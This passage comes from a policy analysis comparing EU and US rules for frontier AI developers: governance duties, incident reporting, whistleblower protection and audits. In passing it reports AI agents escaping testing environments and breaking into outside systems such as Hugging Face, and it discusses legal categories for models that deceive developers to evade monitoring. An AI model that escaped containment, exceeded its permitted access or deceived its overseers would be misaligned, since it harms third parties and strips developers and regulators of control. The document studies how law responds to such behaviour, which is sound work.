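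The Code's first objective warns that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could accept that a company had kept every measure and still find that it had broken the Act. The safe harbour in Measure 8.1 is similarly limited, because it creates a presumption that a company has kept the measure, not that it has obeyed the law.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms without a systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter did not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the Code's copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

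A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that companies that had not signed might receive more requests for information.

How much freedom this leaves Meta depends on what its alternative to the Code has to match. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that refused to sign would still have to show an equivalent for each part of the Code, including Commitment 8.

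Article 55 is more lenient, because the company has to find another way to meet the Act's duties, not the Code's. Meta could argue that its leaders manage risk well without a separate monitoring executive, and the Commission would have to judge whether they do.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Meta refused to sign the Code, and one of the reasons it gave was that the Code contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote this in July 2025 but did not name the measures. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had made a similar complaint about a draft that February, mainly over copyright and outside testing of models. Governance does not seem to have been the industry's main worry. Even xAI, which objected strongly to other parts of the Code, signed the chapter that contains Commitment 8.

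The companies could have made a better legal argument against the governance measures in these comments, which is that EU legislators write a requirement for an accountable person into law when they want one. For example, the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms to have a compliance function independent of their operations, with a head who reports directly to the management body.

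The AI Act has a comparable rule in Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Article 55 has no such rule. A critic could reasonably conclude that the legislators left it out on purpose, and that a passing example in a recital should not be used to add it.

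The reply is that a company can't manage a model's risks unless someone there has that job. Article 55 requires more than a test on the day of release, and the recital describes the work as continuous. Someone has to notice when a safeguard stops working, decide what to do and have the staff to do it. On this view, Commitment 8 only makes explicit what the duty to manage risks already implies. The Code is also voluntary, so a company that disagrees with the Code's interpretation can offer its own.

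This reply works well for the basic parts of Commitment 8. It is hard to imagine a company adequately mitigating systemic risk when nobody had the responsibility or resources to do so. But the reply does not show that the person who monitors risk must be independent of research, or that staff should answer anonymous surveys, since companies could manage risk well without either. The drafters seem to have recognised this, because they made both optional. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against the parts of Commitment 8 that signatories do not strictly have to follow.

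The drafters also accepted in their statement that the Act had limits, citing "challenging legal constraints" and naming whistleblower protection as a remaining gap in EU law. They asked the AI Office to set up its own disclosure channel, which it did four months later. They did not explain which constraints had shaped which measures, but they would have had less reason to seek help elsewhere if they had thought Article 55 could support full whistleblower protection.

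### The Commission starts to enforce the Act

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with annual worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of recipients at more than 30, including Chinese companies.

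Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the subjects of the requests in October. They included security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. To answer this, a company has to describe how it organises its own testing.

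That question became urgent over the summer, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

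Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

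The AI Office may also struggle to investigate how a company is run, because that takes more staff than reading its test results. In 2025 the Code's drafters recommended 100 people for the Office's AI safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

### The research exemption

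The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission's guidance page *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption in similar terms.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's report of the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to claim that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus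 escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to give the Commission this power, but it does not show that the Act does so. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, not on where the damage occurs. The same article excludes real-world testing from the exemption, but an accidental break-in hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory.

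The Commission may do better to focus on the company instead of the escaped model. Article 55 already applied to OpenAI and Anthropic because both had other powerful models on the EU market when the incidents happened, and its risk duty covers risks from development. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. By signing the Code, both companies also recognised that risk management should cover development before a model's release.

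A court might still side with the companies, because a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an unreleased model. But if the exemption covers everything before release, "development" in Article 55 applies only to what a company does to a model after release, such as further training, and the legislators probably meant it to cover more.

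OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This weakens the argument that the Act plainly did not apply, but it does not settle the question. A cautious company might report an incident without believing it had to, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

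The exemption is also weaker when a company uses an unreleased model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says a model can count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act could cover a foreign developer whose staff in the EU use the output of an internal system. By that argument, Anthropic might have needed a Model Report for Model 2 after all, if its European employees used it for work.

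### Whether the Commission could fine a company for having no risk officer

A signatory that has never made anyone responsible for monitoring systemic risk has broken Commitment 8, even if it tests its models well and has had no serious incidents. But the Commission would find it difficult to fine the company for that alone.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds or misstates information, ignores a request for measures, or refuses access to a model. Breaking the Code is not one of these grounds, so the Commission would have to show that, by not having a monitor, the company had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The company would cite its test results and clean record in response. It could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine, and the court might be reluctant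 to approve a penalty based on an example in a recital.

The lack of an officer would matter much more after an accident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring. If an investigation of a similar case found that nobody had been responsible for checking decisions not to run monitoring, the company would struggle to deny negligence. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether this means only reducing fines for kept commitments or also increasing them for broken ones.

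The Commission also could not easily order the company to appoint someone. Article 93 allows it to request measures that bring a provider into line with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55. It can request measures against systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it might then argue that appointing a monitoring executive is such a measure. It can also restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate, but that would be an extreme response to a vacant post.

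The AI Office can ask a company who monitors systemic risk and whether that person also runs research. If the company falsely claimed to have an independent monitor, the Commission could fine it for supplying incorrect information, without having to prove that any of its models was dangerous. A company that admitted it had no independent monitor would avoid that fine but would have to explain how it manages systemic risk without one.

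## Which duties American laws and bills copied

American legislators wrote duties on the company directly into their bills, whereas the drafters of the EU's Code had to derive the requirement for a risk officer from a general duty to manage risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, hire outside auditors and protect any employee who reported a serious danger. Three states have since passed laws that make large developers describe their internal governance, but none requires a company to put a particular person in charge.

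### From SB 1047 to Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the most demanding of the state laws and bills. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against sophisticated attackers and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

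After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They drew partly on the history of industries such as tobacco, whose companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. The report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and incident reporting. SB 53 followed the report closely, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, which described the bill as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law. Since the experts' emphasis on transparency and the companies' objections both favoured a lighter law, it is hard to tell which of them kept any particular duty out of SB 53.

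New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Hochul signed it in December, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced most of the act with California's wording and take effect on 1 January 2027.

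Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts three states with such statutes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for federal law. The third is Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 | Illinois (2026) |
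|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Senior personnel, and a signed yearly statement | None | Senior personnel | None, only a contact for official inquiries | None, but auditors assess the role of senior personnel |
| Internal governance | Carry out the protocol as written | Describe it in the framework | No separate duty | Describe it "in detail" | Describe it, as in SB 53 |
| Anonymous channel | Yes, open to contractors' staff | Yes, for safety staff | None | None | Yes, for safety staff |
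| Protection from retaliation | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and officers | Safety staff | None | None | Safety staff, with weaker remedies |
| Security | Reasonable protections for the model | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights | Describe reasonable protections in the protocol | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Internal-use reporting | A statement within 30 days of a model's first use | Summaries every three months, or on the company's own schedule | None | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
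| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. That seems right for the published framework, since a company has little reason to write a different one for each state. It is less true of staff protections, which still depend on where employees work.

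### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, because a single model brings a company under it and many of the duties then concern the company as a whole.

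The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation from the first training run to later stages.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and not punish safety staff who report dangers. Only large developers have to write a framework, summarise their risk assessments and run an anonymous reporting channel. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, and left that problem to a later law.

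A large developer has to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
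5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders
8. spotting critical safety incidents and dealing with them
9. "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

About half of these subjects (standards, updates, security, incidents and governance) involve work that a company would do once, however many models it had. Only the ninth, governance, concerns who is in charge, and a company just has to describe its arrangements. Anthropic can describe its Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI its Safety Advisory Group, but another company could describe something much weaker, because SB 53 sets no minimum. According to the California Assembly analysis of an earlier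 version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

The duty on internal use is more concrete. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, these summaries may be the only regular reports that an American state receives. New York and Illinois copied the duty but require the state to agree to any different schedule, a small but sensible change. None of the three laws sets out how thorough the underlying assessment must be.

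### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
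- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

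Three of these four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights, even if the model were the most capable in the world, unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The EU's Code gives a company five days to report the same theft. The fourth kind does not require harm and is probably the most useful, because it means a developer must report a model that has learned to evade monitoring before the model causes damage.

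The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies to missing or incomplete documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. For the smallest large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but this penalty clause does not apply to them.

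### Who can report a danger, and to whom

SB 53 adds a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

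The second ground covers dangers that are not illegal, which partly addresses a concern in the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". But SB 53 does not protect reports to the press. It also does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, the kind at issue in Korbak's dismissal.

SB 1047 would have protected employees whatever their job. SB 53 probably does not cover an engineer who manages customer accounts and notices that one customer has no biological-weapons classifiers. The engineer can fall back on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report legal violations. SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, so if the missing classifiers breach the framework, they also breach the law, and section 1102.5 applies. That section does not protect an engineer who reports a danger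 that breaks no rule.

When a large developer receives a report through its anonymous channel, it must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

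For covered employees in California, these rules now require more of Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies promise in their published policies. Anthropic does not promise to tell employees the result of an investigation, and OpenAI promises an update on misconduct but not on an AI safety concern.

Under California's law, a covered employee who sues for retaliation first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. European law requires less proof than California's from both the employee and the employer. The California court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so it has to consider the effect on other employees who might want to speak up.

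The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the protected reports and the reporting channel almost word for word, but omits most of the provisions that make them enforceable. It has no rule on the burden of proof, no provision for the employee's legal fees and no temporary relief. Employees cannot sue under the act, and retaliation is not among the violations that carry a penalty. An employee who faced retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

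### The officer and the auditor

SB 1047 required a developer to designate senior personnel who would ensure that employees and contractors followed the protocol, and who would monitor and report on how the company carried it out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it that June, also required a developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". SB 53 has no such requirement, and New York dropped its own when it adopted California's text.

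In New York, only a contact person remains. The New York State Senate (2026) text requires each large developer to file a statement listing its owners, its addresses and three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. That role requires no power over a release, so a junior lawyer could fill it.

The loss matters less than it may seem, because neither SB 1047 nor the earlier RAISE Act required the senior personnel to be independent of research. Anthropic's chief science officer would have qualified. The more valuable duty was probably SB 1047's yearly statement of compliance. The bill required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the statement and describe the documents and tests they had relied on to check that the company was complying. This would have given that executive a reason to find out whether it was. None of the three state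 laws requires such a statement.

SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year. The New York State Senate bill, as introduced in March 2025, would have too, and it also protected employees, contractors and advisers who reported dangers. Legislators removed the audit and these protections before the June vote, and New York aligned its law with California's only later. Illinois then revived the audit requirement in nearly the same words as New York's abandoned draft.

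Illinois requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", but does not require the company to designate anyone. The phrase comes from SB 1047 and the first New York draft, which both had a separate clause requiring the company to do so. An auditor who found nobody in charge could still report this as a weakness, and the company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. That may be enough to persuade most companies to appoint someone.

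In Illinois, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The company can redact the copy of the audit report it gives the state, whereas SB 1047 and New York's first draft let the attorney general see the full report on request.

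The audit has a more basic limit. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, it checks whether companies comply with their own standards, not whether those standards are good enough.

### New York's office and its 72-hour deadline

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The 72-hour deadline was in New York's bill from the beginning, but in 2026 the state adopted California's definition of an incident, which is far narrower than New York's previous one.

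The June 2025 text covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting in ways no user had requested. Each counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. An agent that broke into a government health portal might well have met that test. The amended law requires developers to report sooner, but it covers fewer events. Illinois also combines a 72-hour deadline with California's definition.

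New York also created an office, funded by the large developers, to run the law. The attorney general can still sue, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers now send their reports to this office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require most of them to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board. The department therefore has long experience with company-wide duties, although the AI law contains few of them.

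The office can write rules, and may consider further requirements to report or publish information. It could probably ask companies to describe their governance in more detail. Nothing in the act suggests that it could order a company to appoint an officer.

The frameworks that the two states require cover the same ten subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the wording of the laws differs slightly. California's developers must describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York's must describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A company that wrote one vague sentence on governance might therefore have a harder time defending it in New York.

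Morrison Foerster also notes that the amended act has no whistleblower protections. New York's general labour law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety, but it does not give them an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

### When a company's own framework becomes law

A large developer in California now risks a penalty, as well as damage to its reputation, if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York and Illinois have copied the rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

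Anthropic responded by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other regulations. It announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be. Most of what outsiders know about the company's officer, board votes and handling of complaints comes from the voluntary policy. If Anthropic breaks a promise in that policy, California can penalise it for breaching its framework only if the promise is also part of the framework the law requires.

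Anthropic's voluntary policy may not be fully separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The voluntary policy fits that definition very well, and an attorney general could argue that the company cannot choose which of the two documents counts. Anthropic would reply that the law means the one written to cover the ten subjects. Another clause applies more clearly, because it forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could break the law if its voluntary policy said a safeguard was running when the company knew it was not. Changing its mind about a plan, or making a reasonable mistake in good faith, would not violate this clause.

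The main criticism of enforceable frameworks is that they reward vagueness. Suppose one company promises that two outside groups will test every model for three weeks, and another promises "appropriate external input". If each uses one group for two weeks, only the first company has broken the law, so any competent lawyer would recommend the second wording.

SB 1047 seems to have been written with this in mind. It would have required a protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. New York's first draft had almost the same clause, but legislators removed it before the June vote. None of the three laws in force or due to take effect has such a clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the state laws necessary steps but said they "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy".

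There are reasons to doubt that penalties will make companies write vaguer frameworks. Companies were already writing vague ones, such as Google's in 2024, before any law penalised them for breaking specific ones. A $1 million penalty is also too small to make a company with billions in revenue rewrite its whole framework, although that also makes it a weak incentive to comply. Finally, a company cannot weaken its framework in secret, because it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

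Williams and Freund would rather a company state honest limits than make commitments it will not follow, which also supports making modest promises. Readers lose little if the law causes companies to remove promises they never meant to keep.

The critics are still right that penalizing companies for breaking their promises encourages them to write vague ones. This incentive is strongest for governance, where one subject out of ten has to cover officers, boards, resources and internal checks. The remedy is to set a minimum, such as one named executive with authority to delay a release. Removing the penalty would let companies write specific promises, but it would also let them break those promises.

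### Copying, and common ancestry in older law

In SB 53, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed.

Anthropic introduced its first policy in 2023 as a set of "technical and organizational protocols", and SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same words to define the document they require. European data protection law has long used the similar phrase "technical and organisational measures", so the shared wording alone is weak evidence of copying. But the laws also require thresholds, safeguards tied to them and protection for "unreleased model weights", a phrase from the White House commitments of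 July 2023. The companies' documents are clearly the main source for this part of the laws.

The states also copied each other, sometimes carelessly. New York's legislators found in 2026 that AI could bring advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase that had appeared in SB 1047 in California, where the need is more pressing. They reproduced most of California's findings on transparency in the same order, but skipped the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument. They also moved the duty to report on internal use to a different section without correcting a cross-reference, so the clause that keeps those reports confidential refers to a section that no longer mentions them.

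The protections for staff come from older laws, not from AI companies. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof repeats, nearly word for word, a 2003 section of California's Labor Code that applies to every industry. SB 53 also lets employees report a "specific and substantial danger", a test that closely resembles the one in federal law for government whistleblowers.

Legislators could have taken the anonymous reporting channel from the companies' frameworks or from older law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It also makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, much as SB 1047 would have made a senior officer sign a statement on safety. Anthropic may also have been following the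 Act when it promised its own channel. Legislators added monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors in SB 1047, and kept both in SB 53.

Similar wording is not always evidence that one text copied another. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of companies "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft, defines related companies in similar terms. American securities regulations have used this wording for decades, so the House definition could have come from them rather than from SB 53.

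The law may now be influencing companies too. SB 53, which has its own quarterly reporting rule, took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic later added quarterly board updates on noncompliance reports to its voluntary policy. Anthropic has not given the law as its reason, but running two reporting schedules for the same complaints would make little sense.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and developers have tried to influence what one might contain. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted together. Anthropic and Google have published blueprints too. The states made existing practices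 from the companies' frameworks compulsory, whereas in the blueprints the companies are proposing the law itself.

The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would restore much of what the states dropped. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its framework, and publish regular risk reports. The government would set minimum standards that it could raise but not lower, and protect whistleblowers by statute. Its examiners would inspect developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The group gives a good reason for combining inspections with model tests. Tests can reveal that a developer did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, and inspectors can catch a developer that never ran the test.

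Americans for Responsible Innovation also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. But the administration has so far relied on promises from companies about how they organise themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

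Both duties are company-wide, and both are easier to check than the 2023 promise to the White House about "empowering trust and safety teams", because whether a company has an auditor by the deadline is a yes-or-no question. However, the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. OpenAI has had a Preparedness team since 2023 and might already meet the first duty.

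Three proposals before Congress in early December were more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Effect on how a company is run |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Leaves more of the standards to the company |
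| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Mostly indirect, since approval concerns one model at a time |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Direct, through a permanent outside presence |

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into a company's operations, but its evaluators would work for the government. They might notice that staff had switched off a safeguard, though the company would still need an executive responsible for keeping it on. The draft's liability rule could encourage a company to appoint one by making it pay for its agents' break-ins. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

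None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois could keep its audits and California its whistleblower chapter, whichever of them Congress passed.

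## Checking whether a company keeps its own framework

California, New York and Illinois can penalise a company for breaking its own framework only if someone discovers the breach. Outsiders can often check whether a company has met its duties about models. If a developer reports that its new model is poor at hacking, another laboratory can run a similar test on the released model and compare results. Company-wide duties are harder to check, because testing a model doesn't show whether a chief executive talked a safety officer into approving its release.

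The distinction is rough. Outsiders usually get a model with its safeguards on, so they can't easily repeat tests the developer ran without them. And some company-wide duties, such as publishing a report by a certain date, are very easy to check. But outsiders can generally see only that a company has set up a process, not how people there use it.

| Duty | What an outsider can see | What takes inside evidence |
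|---|---|---|
| Test a new model | Published results, and how the released model behaves | Results for versions without safeguards |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The date and the redactions | Whether the company left out a problem it knew about |
| Keep a responsible officer | Sometimes the officer's name and other job | Whether the officer has ever refused a release |
| Run a reporting channel for staff | The policy, if the company publishes it | How many people used the channel, and what happened to them |
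| Protect model weights | Break-ins that become public | Whether the controls work on every computer |

An officer's job title can show a lack of independence, for example if the officer also runs research. But an officer with no other role isn't necessarily independent, because the chief executive may have appointed them.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short:

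- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in the policy.

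Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but the third lapse is more worrying because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

Anthropic responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy. It extended the deadline from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Each change may have been sensible, since a rushed test is less useful than a slightly late one. But a company that writes its own rules and finds its own breaches can always decide that the rule was wrong.

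All four lapses concerned model testing. By then Anthropic also had duties to report to its board every quarter and to keep an officer in charge of the policy, and it disclosed no lapse in either. It may have fully met both duties, or a late test may have been easier to detect in the review, because tests are dated, than a quarterly report that gave the directors very little information.

### The yearly review of procedure

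Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to regularly reviewing its own implementation of the policy and to commissioning a third party, about once a year, to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Suppose a third party reviewed a release that some of the company's evaluators had opposed. The reviewer could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it and that the evaluators' comments had reached the board with the next Risk Report. The reviewer would not have to consider whether the approval was reasonable.

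There is a good case for this limit, because checking procedure takes documents and interviews, while judging a model's risk takes technical experts, and Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to such experts under a separate arrangement. But the limit matters more when a policy relies more on procedure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, observed that Anthropic was replacing specific safeguards with something closer to a general argument that a model is safe. It said this made the procedural checks "super important", but that the procedure for big decisions amounted to little more than the chief executive and the RSO deciding, and that strong third-party auditing would have been more ambitious. The criticism is stronger now because Anthropic moved further from fixed safeguards in 2026.

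Anthropic can also choose almost anyone as its procedural reviewer. The policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them, but it sets neither condition for the procedural reviewer. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish the procedural reviewer's findings either. The company's public log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, includes no results from an outside procedural review.

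Reviewers can learn things that the public can't. According to AIWI, for example, Anthropic informally told METR about the use of its staff reporting channel. Even a published summary of that information would let outsiders see whether staff use the channel.

### The Code's framework assessment

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assess both their framework and their adherence to it. Under Measure 1.3, they must do this at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their adherence. Such grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, or a safeguard that is becoming less effective.

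The assessment has two parts:

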